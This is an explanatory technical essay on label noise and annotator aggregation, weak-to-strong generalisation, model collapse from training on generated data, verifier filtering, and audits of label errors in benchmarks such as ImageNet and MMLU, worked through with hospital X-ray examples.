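Equal error rates do less harm. If annotators mislabel 20 percent of ill patients and 20 percent of healthy ones, a patient whose probability of illness is p is labelled ill with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, which crosses 0.5 where p does. The more likely label therefore still matches the more likely condition, and a model trained on these labels can make the right decisions. Its confidence can still be wrong, because the label probabilities are closer to 0.5 than the true ones. For example, 0.90 becomes 0.74.

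Error rates can also vary from film to film. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, work out when the best decision survives. Where a + b is below 1 for a given film, the decision stays the same if

(a − b) / [(2p − 1)(1 − a − b)] < 1

When the two error rates are equal, the left side is zero and the condition always holds. With the radiologists' rates, it fails only for films between 0.50 and 0.69, as in the table. But if radiologists miss 95 percent of the faint infections and wrongly flag 5 percent of healthy patients with similar films, a + b equals 1 and the probability of a positive label is 0.05 whether or not the patient is ill. The labels on those films then carry no information about who is ill, so no cut-off can separate the ill from the healthy.

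The rule for more than two classes is similar. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that noise leaves the best decision unchanged exactly when, for every input, the most likely true class is also the most likely label. Tasks with many classes can therefore tolerate a lot of evenly spread noise. With 1,000 classes and 99 percent of labels replaced at random, the correct label still appears about ten times as often as any particular wrong one. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) puts the limit at 99.9 percent. Human mistakes are seldom spread so evenly, and a far lower error rate can then change the best decision. If annotators label 60 percent of malamutes as huskies, an ideal learner will label even clear pictures of malamutes as huskies.

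Even when label errors leave the best decision unchanged, a particular method may not find it. Cannings and colleagues simulated two classes, one nine times as common as the other, and flipped 30 percent of the training labels. The best possible error was 7.0 percent. Two flexible methods, nearest neighbours and support vector machines, did fairly well given enough data, but linear discriminant analysis stayed worse however much data it had. That method relies on the average of each labelled group, and about 79 percent of the examples labelled as the rare class belonged to the common one.

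### What voting can cure

Developers often give each item to several annotators and keep the majority label. If five annotators each err on 20 percent of items, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only when at least three err together:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

If five annotators each mislabel 20 percent of items in a two-class task, and their errors are independent, a majority vote cuts the error to 5.8 percent. If all five err on the same items, it stays at 20 percent. Most groups fall somewhere between. For example, all five might mislabel the same hard 10 percent of the items, with the rest of each annotator's errors independent. Voting then leaves an error of about 11 percent, and adding more annotators like these cannot bring it below 10 percent.

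Voting can also reduce the shift in the cut-off. With three independent radiologists per film, a model trained on the majority labels would classify a film as positive above a true probability of 0.63 instead of 0.69, which is closer to 0.50 but still too high.

A panel's votes are less informative when its members' errors are more strongly correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses a standard formula for the effective number of independent votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of annotators and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 1,000 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of models with the same average correlation would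 be equivalent to no more than 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of the items, compared with about 94 percent for a simulated panel with the same individual error patterns but independent votes. The best single model scored 71.8 percent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be readings that many people also held, but that would not make the nine votes more independent.

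The correlation between pairs of voters does not fully determine how accurate their majority is, because it does not determine how often all of them err at once. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) therefore assumes a particular pattern of dependence among three voters, each right with probability p > 1/2. The majority's accuracy then falls steadily from 3p² − 2p³ to p as the correlation rises from 0 to 1. The paper compares this result with trading calls by three language models whose errors had a correlation of 0.96. Their majority was right 59.9 percent of the time, roughly the same as one model alone, whereas independent errors would have given 64.9 percent.

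Human annotators can share errors for social reasons. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) compared how different groups of people judged the same Wikipedia comments. Native English speakers called 16.9 percent of the comments toxic, while other annotators called 11.8 percent toxic. Annotators over 30 also flagged more comments than younger ones. A majority vote will tend to follow whichever group supplies most of the annotators, and hiring more people from that group will only make the result more stable.

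### Estimating annotators' errors without an answer key

A simple vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each annotator's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They had patient records in mind. For the hospital, the method would work like this:

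1. Give each film a provisional probability of pneumonia equal to its share of the votes. If two of three radiologists read it as pneumonia, it starts at 0.67.
2. Estimate each radiologist's error rates as if these probabilities were fractions of patients. The miss rate is the total probability of pneumonia over the films that the radiologist read as healthy, divided by the total over all the films. The false-alarm rate follows in the same way from the probabilities of health. The average probability over all films estimates s, the share of patients who are ill.
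3. Recalculate each film's probability as sA / (sA + (1 − s)B). Here A is the probability of the readings it received if the patient is ill, found by multiplying the radiologists' individual probabilities together, and B is the same quantity if the patient is healthy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Under this method, one accurate annotator can outweigh two less accurate ones. Suppose the estimates show that one radiologist misses 10 percent of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy patients, while two others each miss 40 percent and wrongly flag 30 percent. The first reads a film as pneumonia and the other two read it as healthy. The probability of these three readings is A = 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the patient has pneumonia and B = 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245 if the patient is healthy. If a fifth of patients have pneumonia, the probability that this patient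 has it is about 0.60.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method for combining models that label the same items but have different systematic biases. It also describes GLAD, an extension that allows for some items being harder than others. GLAD sets the probability of a correct label to 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. An annotator with α = 1 is right 88 percent of the time on an item with β = 2, and half the time on an item with β = 0.

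All of this depends on having enough overlapping labels. One radiologist yields a single number, the share of positive readings, which can't determine three unknowns: the prevalence and the two error rates. Two radiologists yield three independent frequencies for five unknowns, and three yield seven frequencies for seven unknowns. Hanada and Futami describe a way to use only two radiologists, by splitting the cases into groups with different rates of illness. Two groups give six frequencies for six unknowns, provided each radiologist's error rates are the same in both groups.

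Even with enough annotators, the data would look the same if one swapped the true classes "ill" and "healthy" and adjusted every error rate to match. Choosing between the two versions requires an outside assumption, such as that a particular radiologist does better than chance.

Shared errors are a more serious problem in practice. Step 3 multiplies the radiologists' probabilities together, which is valid only if their errors are independent once the patient's condition is known. Suppose two readers who err 20 percent of the time always copy each other, a third errs 10 percent of the time, and half the patients are ill. The pair reads a film as pneumonia and the third reader disagrees. Treating the pair as two independent readers gives a probability of pneumonia of 0.64, but the correct probability is 0.31, because the second copy adds no information. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for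 LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a subtler example with three model annotators, in which assuming independence also reverses the label even though every individual error rate is correct. In Kohli's tests, neither the Dawid–Skene method nor weighting the models by accuracy closed more than 11 percent of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers.

The method also assumes that every item has one true class. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) notes that extensions that model different groups of annotators usually keep this assumption. If two groups have different but defensible ideas of what counts as an insult, the method has to treat at least one group's view as an error.

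### Hard cases, biased annotators and real differences of view

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow from survey research and psychology to break disagreement into parts. They treat a label as a measurement, and its error as a sum:

error = item difficulty + annotator bias + situational noise

Item difficulty affects everyone who labels the item, as when an X-ray is blurred. Annotator bias is one person's lasting tendency, such as a radiologist calling every doubtful shadow pneumonia. Situational noise comes from passing influences such as tiredness, which can lead the same person to label the same X-ray differently on another day. For tasks without a single right answer, the framework adds a term for each annotator's own interpretation of each item, so two people can disagree and both label correctly under their own interpretations.

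These parts call for different remedies. Asking the same radiologist to read a film again can average out errors caused by tiredness, but not a habit of over-calling. Adding radiologists with different habits helps with that. Neither remedy helps with a film that everyone misreads in the same way, and when disagreement comes from real differences of view, averaging removes information about those differences that the developer may have wanted to keep.

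Chew and colleagues tested which parts matter in practice using 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had labelled the pairs for whether one sentence followed from the other, and had explained their choices. Two months later, the same people judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense, without knowing who had written it. The researchers could therefore define an error either as a label that disagreed with the consensus or as one that its own annotator later rejected.

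Items mattered most when errors were measured against the consensus. A difference of one standard deviation between items multiplied the odds of an error by about 2.1, compared with 1.35 for a similar difference between annotators. Items that Chew and colleagues classed as ambiguous had nine times the odds of an error, but this is partly circular because they identified ambiguity from the annotations themselves. When errors were measured against annotators' own later judgements, a similar difference between annotators multiplied the odds by about 3.3, and the difference between items hardly mattered. Annotators were even somewhat less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items.

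Chew and colleagues conclude that individual interpretation describes this task better than a single shared truth. That seems plausible, but four annotators are a small sample for estimating how people vary. When the annotators judged one another's labels, differences between items were almost as large as differences between judges. Some pairs did agree more often than their general strictness would predict. That agreement could reflect a shared point of view or, as the researchers acknowledge, a shared shortcut or similar training.

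### How a student can beat its teacher and keep its bias

The noise formula fits a teacher model less well than it fits a panel of doctors. A doctor may know things about the patient that the film doesn't show, but a teacher given only the film produces the same answer for identical films, whether or not the patients are ill. Its errors are therefore tied to particular films, and splitting them into a systematic part and a random part is more useful than applying the formula.

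Say the teacher scores how severe each patient's pneumonia is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores are on average 0.1 too high, and on top of that they vary randomly with a variance of 0.04, independently from film to film. Its mean squared error is

0.1² + 0.04 = 0.05

because the random part has an average of zero and the cross term vanishes. A student that can't reproduce every quirk of the teacher will smooth its scores over similar films. If it effectively averages n of them, its error is 0.01 + 0.04/n, which is 0.02 for four films and 0.011 for forty. With enough films it approaches 0.01 and stops there. The student has then removed four fifths of its teacher's error, but every score is still 0.1 too high.

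Researchers have used this account to explain *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a capable student outperforms the weaker teacher that labelled its data. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove that the expected gap between the student's error and the teacher's depends on how far their predictions differ. In the severity example, the mean squared difference between the perfectly smoothed student and its teacher is 0.04, which equals the improvement. Xu and colleagues also find that a student is more likely to outperform its teacher when it comes close to the teacher's average prediction, so disagreeing with the teacher isn't useful in itself. They give a condition under which making the student larger brings it close to that average.

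Training for too long can undo the gain. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) tracks a student's error over time in a simplified kind of neural network. Early in training the student has learned little, so its systematic error is large. That error then falls, while the student picks up more of its particular teacher's random error. If training never stops, the student ends up exactly as inaccurate as its teacher, but at an intermediate point it can be much more accurate.

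These explanations apply best when the teacher's errors are mostly random. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) traces the student's advantage to aspects of the data that the two models represent differently, where the teacher's random errors do not carry over to the student. The analysis covers only teachers and students that are both capable enough for the task, and the paper suggests that a different mechanism may operate when systematic error dominates. Averaging alone would not remove systematic error, but a stronger student might, for example, already represent the right answer better than its teacher can.

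### Using the teacher to estimate the student's errors

Yamamoto and Wainwright propose a way to remove some of that bias. In their setting, one hospital has films with reliable labels, and a second has films without labels. A teacher learns from the first hospital's labeled films, and a student must perform well at the second hospital. Ordinary distillation, which they call soft matching, would train the student on the teacher's scores for the second hospital's films.

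Their theorem that direct matching can leave a lasting error, however much data there is, concerns kernel ridge regression, which fits a curve to data while penalising complicated curves. Too strong a penalty makes the fitted curve too flat. The teacher has a fixed penalty of this kind, while the student's penalty can be adjusted. In the cases they construct, even the best student penalty leaves an error for some true curve, though this does not prove that direct matching always fails. The theorem also covers cases where both hospitals see the same mix of films, so a biased teacher is enough to cause the problem.

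Their alternative, *residual-as-teacher*, has the teacher estimate the student's errors instead of the labels. In each round, the student predicts the labels at the first hospital, and the teacher learns to use the films to predict the student's errors there. The teacher then estimates the student's errors at the second hospital, and the student adjusts its predictions using those estimates.

A teacher that halves every value shows why the residual method can work. If the right answer is 1, the teacher outputs 0.5, and a student trained by direct matching learns 0.5. Under the residual method, the teacher instead outputs half of the student's remaining error, and the student adds that to its current answer. A student that starts at 0 moves to 0.5, then to 0.75, and reaches about 0.97 after five rounds. The teacher is still just as biased, but its bias applies only to the student's remaining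 error, which shrinks each round.

Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that, in the constructed cases, the method's error falls with more labelled data at the best rate any method could achieve. In one typical case, eight times as much data cuts the error to a quarter.

The method does not remove every kind of bias. A teacher that added 0.1 to every estimate would add it to the estimated errors too, and the student would still finish 0.1 away from the truth. The residuals also depend on the first hospital's labels, so if those are radiologists' readings, the method will bring the student closer to the readings, including their missed cases. It needs no labels from the second hospital, but it assumes that a given film means the same thing in both places. Because the teacher must learn a new set of errors in every round, someone who can only query a finished teacher can't use the method as described.

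Yamamoto and Wainwright also ran simulations, including some with small neural networks that the theorem does not cover. Direct matching levelled off at a higher error, while the residual method kept improving with more data. They then tested both methods on photographs from ImageNette, a set of 13,394 images in ten easily distinguished classes. The teachers were small neural networks trained on clean images, and the students had to classify pixelated or distorted ones. Direct matching did slightly better when the distortion was mild, but the residual method overtook it as the distortion increased. On images with elastic blur, the residual method's lead was much larger when the more biased of the two teachers was used.

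## What mathematics shows about training repeatedly on generated data

A student model's outputs can train the next model, whose outputs can train another. Researchers call each round of training and generating a *generation*. Many warn of *model collapse* over successive generations, but they use that term for several different problems.

### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. In the table, "error" means average error on real data.

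| What counts as collapse | Main concern |
|---|---|
| Error rises rapidly and severely | Growing error |
| Error rises at all, compared with training on real data alone | Growing error |
| Error grows without limit over the generations | Growing error |
| The spread of outputs shrinks towards zero | Lost variety |
| Whole clusters of cases vanish or blur together | Lost variety |
| Rare cases vanish | Lost variety |
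| Outputs appear that real data would never contain | Invented content |
| Error falls more slowly as the training data grow | Slower improvement |

Two groups can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows model collapse. In an experiment with face images, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because error had risen, while another group cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had not occurred, because error had stopped rising.

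### How variety disappears

Suppose a hospital fits a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, to the temperatures of 100 real patients by estimating its mean and variance (a measure of spread). It then draws 100 artificial temperatures from the curve, fits a new curve to those alone, and repeats the process. Discarding the earlier data at each generation is called *replacement*.

The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. Its variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because that mean sits in the middle of the sample, the distances come out slightly too small. With n examples per generation,

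expected variance after t fits = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

For n = 100, each fit multiplies the expected variance by 0.99. After 100 fits, about 37 percent of it remains.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects this bias but does not prevent collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) study the corrected version in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in any single run still shrinks to zero with probability one. This happens because the random changes multiply. A number that rises or falls by half with equal chance keeps the same average, but one rise and one fall leave it at 75 percent of its starting value. After many generations, most runs have almost no spread, and a few with very large spread keep the average up. In the hospital example, the median run keeps about 36 percent of its variance after 100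 corrected fits, compared with 13 percent under maximum likelihood.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse by what happens in a single run. This definition suits developers, who train one sequence of models and never see the average over thousands of runs.

The mean of the curve also drifts. Schaeffer and colleagues show that, with the corrected variance, the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. This growth comes from the drifting mean, not the lost spread. So even in this simple example, lost variety and growing error have different causes, and fixing one may not fix the other.

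Rare categories can disappear much sooner. If 1 percent of pneumonia cases are of a rare type, the chance that 100 generated cases include none of that type is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If none appear, a model that learns frequencies by counting will give the rare type a probability of zero. It can never generate that type, so no later model can recover it.

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures variety as the chance that two random draws belong to different types. On average, this chance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n per generation, as the variance does. Eventually only one type remains, and the probability that a given type survives equals its original frequency. The rare pneumonia would be the only type left in 1 percent of runs and vanish in the rest, so its average frequency across runs would stay at 1 percent throughout.

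### The speed of collapse

Words and spread disappear more slowly when the samples are larger. Suresh and colleagues find that the number of generations before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. By their formula, a word that occurred once has about a 16 percent chance of surviving ten generations of replacement, while a word that occurred 100 times is almost certain to survive. The spread of a bell curve disappears over a number of generations roughly proportional to the sample size.

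Schaeffer and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the web, which they estimate holds about a quadrillion tokens of public text, and conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Their estimate treats the web as one sample from a single distribution. But a language model has to learn what comes next in each context, and Seddik and colleagues point out that most contexts have few examples, so variety within one context could disappear quickly. Real networks also share what they learn between similar contexts, unlike a model that only counts. The estimate is reassuring about a total loss of variety, but not about the loss of rare facts, such as a drug interaction mentioned on three web pages.

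### Keeping the earlier data

Under *accumulation*, developers keep the earlier data and add the new. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compare this with replacement for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If the data have d inputs, n examples per generation and random label noise of variance σ², the first model's expected squared error is

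E = σ²d / (n − d − 1)

With replacement, each generation adds another E, so the error after G generations is G × E, a result that *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) had already established. With accumulation it is

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²) ≤ E × π²/6 ≈ 1.64E

The second model shows where the fractions come from. Half its data are real and half come from the first model, which was fitted to the random error in the real data. That error therefore carries over in full, but the new noise affects only the generated half. By generation i, the newest batch is 1/i of the data, so its noise moves the fit by 1/i as much as it would under replacement and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The squared-error fractions never sum to more than π²/6, however many generations follow.

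The table gives the error for 10 inputs, 111 examples per generation and a noise variance of 1. In the middle column, developers discard the old data each time but generate enough new data to make the training set as large as it is under accumulation.

| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with growing datasets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
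| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

Larger datasets explain only part of the advantage of accumulation. When datasets grow but consist entirely of generated examples, the error still increases without limit, though only logarithmically.

The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, so the model can represent it exactly. It also assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, at least d + 2 examples per generation, and the same number of new examples each time. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extend the bound to a broad family of statistical models, including logistic regression, provided the datasets are large. In their version of the bound, the final model under accumulation is always at least as accurate as one trained on 60 percent of the original real data alone. Under replacement, the equivalent share is 10 percent after ten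 generations and keeps falling.

Accumulation also protects rare cases, but only those present in the real data. If the hospital's 100 real records include one patient with the rare pneumonia, that record stays in the training set, so the type can't disappear from it. Accumulating synthetic data won't supply such a case if the real records contain none.

### A fixed share of biased data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion, also for linear regression. They train one model on a mixture of real and synthetic data and let the total number of examples, N, grow. When N is much larger than d,

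error ≈ σ²d/N + p²c²

Here p is the share of the data that is synthetic, and c² is the average squared difference between the rule behind the synthetic labels and the true rule. Adding data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error levels off at p²c².

A model fitted to two conflicting rules settles on a weighted average of them. Suppose a generator scores pneumonia severity 0.1 too high, on a scale from 0 to 1, and supplies 10 percent of the training scores. The student will then score patients 0.01 too high no matter how many X-rays it trains on, so its squared error can't fall below 0.0001. Dohmatob and colleagues correctly emphasise that even 1 percent of synthetic data creates such a floor, but the floor depends on the square of the share. At 1 percent it would be 0.000001, which would matter only once every other source of error was about as small.

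Giving the synthetic examples less weight lowers the floor, but developers would have to reduce that weight to zero as the real data grew to remove it. A larger model does not remove the floor either, and can make the damage worse when the synthetic data are poor. The theory predicts that this effect reverses once a model is large enough to fit every training example exactly.

Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any training data that deviate from the real distribution. The theorem would therefore also apply to scores from radiologists who rated every film 0.1 too high. It gives no lower bound on a model's error when the generated data have no systematic error.

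### Bounded error and vanishing error

Both theorems are correct and compatible, because error can stay below a limit without falling to zero. Gerstgrasser and colleagues fix the size of each batch and show that error stays below 1.64 times its starting value, however many generations are trained. Dohmatob and colleagues fix the synthetic share and the bias, and show that error does not fall to zero even as the amount of data grows. In terms of the eight definitions, accumulation prevents error from growing without limit, but a fixed share of biased data still stops improvement.

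The two results also concern different kinds of error. In the accumulation theorem, the generator's error comes only from learning on a finite sample, so a larger first batch of real data improves the generator and lowers the whole bound. In strong model collapse, the generator is biased, and collecting more data doesn't reduce that bias. A hospital that accumulates data from an unbiased generator avoids the minimum error that such bias imposes, but its later models still can't do better, on average, than its first.

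The floor also depends on the order of training. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Li and Zou (2026) analyse stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps. They find that the floor remains when real and synthetic examples are mixed in random order, but that if all the synthetic examples come first, later training on real data gradually removes the bias they left.

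They also give an exact condition for when synthetic data in the first stage beat real data alone. When the model has a single number to learn, synthetic data help exactly when they bring it closer to the right answer than it was at the start. Suppose the right answer is 1, the model starts at 0, and the real stage removes 90 percent of the remaining distance. Ignoring noise, the model finishes 0.1 away without synthetic data. If biased synthetic data first move it to 0.8, it finishes 0.02 away. If they move it to 2.5, it finishes 0.15 away, which is worse than using no synthetic data.

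### Adding fresh real data

Without new information from the world, repeated training can at best preserve what the first model learned. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, study a model that learns the frequencies of categories by counting. In each generation, a share α of the data is fresh and real, and the rest comes from the latest model. If every generation has n examples and R is the first model's error, the error settles at

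R / [1 − (1 − 1/n)(1 − α)²]

For n = 100, the error is 100 times the first model's if none of the data is fresh, about 5 times if 10 percent is fresh, and about 1.3 times if half is. If the datasets also grow without limit, the error falls to zero, even when 90 percent of every dataset is synthetic.

This does not contradict strong model collapse, because Dohmatob and colleagues assume a generator whose bias never changes. Here, the generator's error can rise at first if the datasets grow slowly, but it eventually falls towards zero, making the generated data more accurate.

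Developers could raise the share of real data by filtering out text that a detector marks as synthetic. If 10 percent of the data are real, and the detector keeps 80 percent of the real examples and 30 percent of the synthetic ones, the real share rises to about 23 percent. Filtering also removes 65 percent of the dataset, including a fifth of the real data.

He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, ask how much weight the real data should receive. Suppose that each generation has a fresh real batch and an equally large batch from the previous model, and that the task is to estimate an average. Let v be the squared error from one real batch alone, V the long-run error, and w the weight on the real batch. Then

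V = w²v + (1 − w)²(V + v)

The synthetic batch contributes V + v, the previous model's error plus the batch's own sampling noise. Weighting real and synthetic data equally gives a long-run error of 0.67v. The best weight on the real data is w ≈ 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, which gives 0.62v. He et al. find the same optimum for several broader classes of model.

Synthetic data reduce the error by 38 percent here because the previous model retains information from earlier real batches that the hospital has since deleted. A hospital that kept those batches could reduce the error further by averaging them directly. The result is most useful where privacy law or a similar constraint prevents developers from keeping old records.

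### What a verifier can correct

A verifier can bring in outside information without supplying new examples. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024), a generator gives the wrong label with probability p, and a verifier keeps a fraction φ of the correct examples and ψ of the wrong ones. Correct examples outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data when (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, or

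p < φ / (φ + ψ)

Feng and colleagues prove that, for a family of two-class problems with unlimited generated data, a student below this threshold learns the best possible decisions, while one above it gets every decision wrong.

Suppose the generator is wrong 60 percent of the time, and the verifier keeps 90 percent of correct labels and 30 percent of wrong ones. The threshold for the generator's error rate is then 75 percent. Out of 1,000 examples, the verifier keeps 360 correct and 180 wrong ones, so the student learns the right rule. The verifier can make many mistakes as long as it rejects wrong labels sufficiently more often than correct ones. If it keeps correct and wrong labels at the same rate, the threshold is 50 percent, the same as with no filter, no matter how few it keeps.

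A verifier that shares the generator's bias can make the labels less accurate. Suppose both learned from radiologists who overlook faint infections. On films of such infections, the generator wrongly answers "healthy" 40 percent of the time, and the verifier keeps 80 percent of those wrong labels but only 40 percent of the correct ones. Filtering then lowers the share of correct labels from 60 percent to about 43 percent, so a student that can recognise this kind of film would now learn the wrong answer. The verifier's average accuracy over all films could hide the problem.

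A more capable model can be a worse verifier. In one experiment by Feng and colleagues, Llama 3 was worse than Llama 2 at selecting among Llama 2's outputs for training.

Repeated filtering also moves a model towards the verifier's standard. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this for linear regression and finds that short-term improvement depends on the number of synthetic examples and on how biased and selective the verifier is. Suppose a patient's true severity is 0.5, the generator gives 0.2 on average, and the verifier favours scores near 0.6. If each round of filtering and retraining moves the generator a tenth of the way towards 0.6, it reaches 0.5 after about 13 rounds, and further rounds move it past the correct score. A developer who checked the model only during the first ten rounds would see steady improvement.

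### Networks of models

Most of these theorems describe a single sequence of models, but many developers train on one another's outputs. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent this as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means the second trains on the first's output. Stable sources never change, such as a supply of real data or a model its developers no longer update. Wu and colleagues count a model as collapsed if its error is far greater than it would have been with the same amount of real data.

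One proof shows that, under fairly general conditions, a model collapses exactly when it receives data, directly or through other models, from a model that keeps retraining and gets no data, directly or indirectly, from a stable source. Suppose company A repeatedly trains a model only on its own output, and company B trains a model on A's output together with real data. Both models collapse, because A's error grows without limit and part of it keeps passing to B. If A added some real data at every generation, neither model would collapse.

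A student of a frozen teacher is safe in this sense because the teacher's errors do not grow, though the student can still inherit them. Wu and colleagues assume that every initial model learned from real data drawn from the same target population, so their theorem does not cover a teacher with a lasting bias.

### Where real training departs from the theorems

Replacement is the least realistic of these assumptions. Schaeffer and colleagues note that developers don't delete the internet after training a model, and that their datasets have been growing. Accumulation is closer to practice, but developers usually train on a selection of the available data. Dey and Donoho simulated this by training each model on a random sample of the accumulated data. The error seemed to level off above the bound for full accumulation, though they could not tell whether it was still rising slowly. Synthetic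 text may also accumulate faster than the steady rate that the π²/6 bound assumes.

Real networks do not represent the world exactly, so each generation can add systematic error as well as random error. The fractions in the accumulation bound account only for the random error. Developers also rarely sample from a model as the theorems assume. They often make it favour its most probable outputs, which reduces variety faster than the formulas predict. Rewriting existing text can add variety, because each seed text can bring in facts and rare cases that the generator would not have produced.

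Most of the theorems also treat the distribution of real data as the target, but few developers want a model that writes like the average web page. Generated and checked mathematics solutions differ greatly from web text, and that difference would count as error in the formula for strong model collapse. If the aim is to solve mathematics problems, however, training on those solutions may bring the model closer to its target. This may be why developers often add synthetic data late in training, as with the mid-training mix for Olmo 3, although Li and Zou's analysis favours putting it first.

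## Audits of human-labelled datasets

Many audits of labelled datasets re-examine *test labels*, the answers developers use to score a finished model. Unlike errors in training labels, which can change what a model learns, errors in test labels change only its score. Developers who choose models by score may then pick the worse one.

A model that diagnosed all 1,000 of the hospital's patients correctly would score 90 percent against the radiologists' labels. Mistakes by human graders can distort scores in the same way. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. If graders accept 95 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, a model that is right 90 percent of the time will score 86.5 percent.

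### Ten widely used test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in ten popular datasets of images, text and audio. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used models to find suspects:

1. A model gave each example a probability for every possible label.
2. From these probabilities, they estimated how often people had given each class the label of another, and so how many labels were wrong.
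3. They flagged that number of examples, choosing those where the model most strongly preferred a different label.
4. Five paid workers looked at each flagged example, or at a sample of them in the two largest datasets. If fewer than three saw the original label in it, it counted as an error.

The workers confirmed about half of the suspected label errors. Error rates averaged at least 3.3 percent across the datasets, and ranged from 0.15 percent for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10 percent for QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. The rate for ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, was 5.8 percent.

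These are minimum estimates, because nobody had checked the examples that the models did not flag. Northcutt and colleagues asked experts to review 1,934 ImageNet images, including 1,000 that the model had not flagged. The experts found problems with 16 percent of those 1,000, which brings the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20 percent. But in more than half of these cases the image showed two of the listed objects, so the original label was incomplete rather than false. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on whether an incomplete label counts as an error. Only 3.2 percent of the unflagged images clearly deserved the other label that the experts were offered.

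Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 models on ImageNet as a whole, but it greatly changed their ranking on the images for which workers had agreed on a different label. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to first. NASNet had matched the wrong labels more often, which suggests that it had learned some of the labellers' systematic mistakes. However, the images were selected partly because the predictions of ResNet-50, a network related to ResNet-18, differed from their labels. This probably explains part of ResNet-50's rise from 20th to second, and it may have favoured similar networks too.

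### Benchmarks for language models

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that students collected from free online sources. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-examine 100 random questions from each subject, tracing them to their original sources where possible. They estimate that 6.5 percent of all MMLU questions contain errors. Virology was the worst subject: 57 percent of the sampled questions had errors, and in about 30 percent the official answer was wrong, such as one that gave sending the American army to West Africa as a way to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

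Many errors came from copying. In College Chemistry, software had split multi-line questions, so part of the question became option A and option D disappeared. Other questions lacked necessary context, such as which country's law applied.

Gema and colleagues report large changes in rankings after they removed the faulty questions. In Virology, one version of Llama 3.1 rose from 16th to first, but it had trailed the leader by only 3 percentage points and then tied with three other models. GPT-4's score on Human Sexuality fell from 91 to 43 percent. That drop must have a different cause, because removing faulty questions could produce it only if at least 84 percent of the questions were faulty. The original scores came from a separate leaderboard, so the two test procedures may have differed.

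In Professional Law and Formal Logic, some models matched the official answers at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised those answers during pretraining. If so, the test's errors had entered the training data. In law, however, a model might also guess which answer an unclear question's writer had in mind.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions designed to be harder than MMLU. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and HLE's makers offered $500,000 in prizes. A question went on to human review only if leading models failed to answer it.

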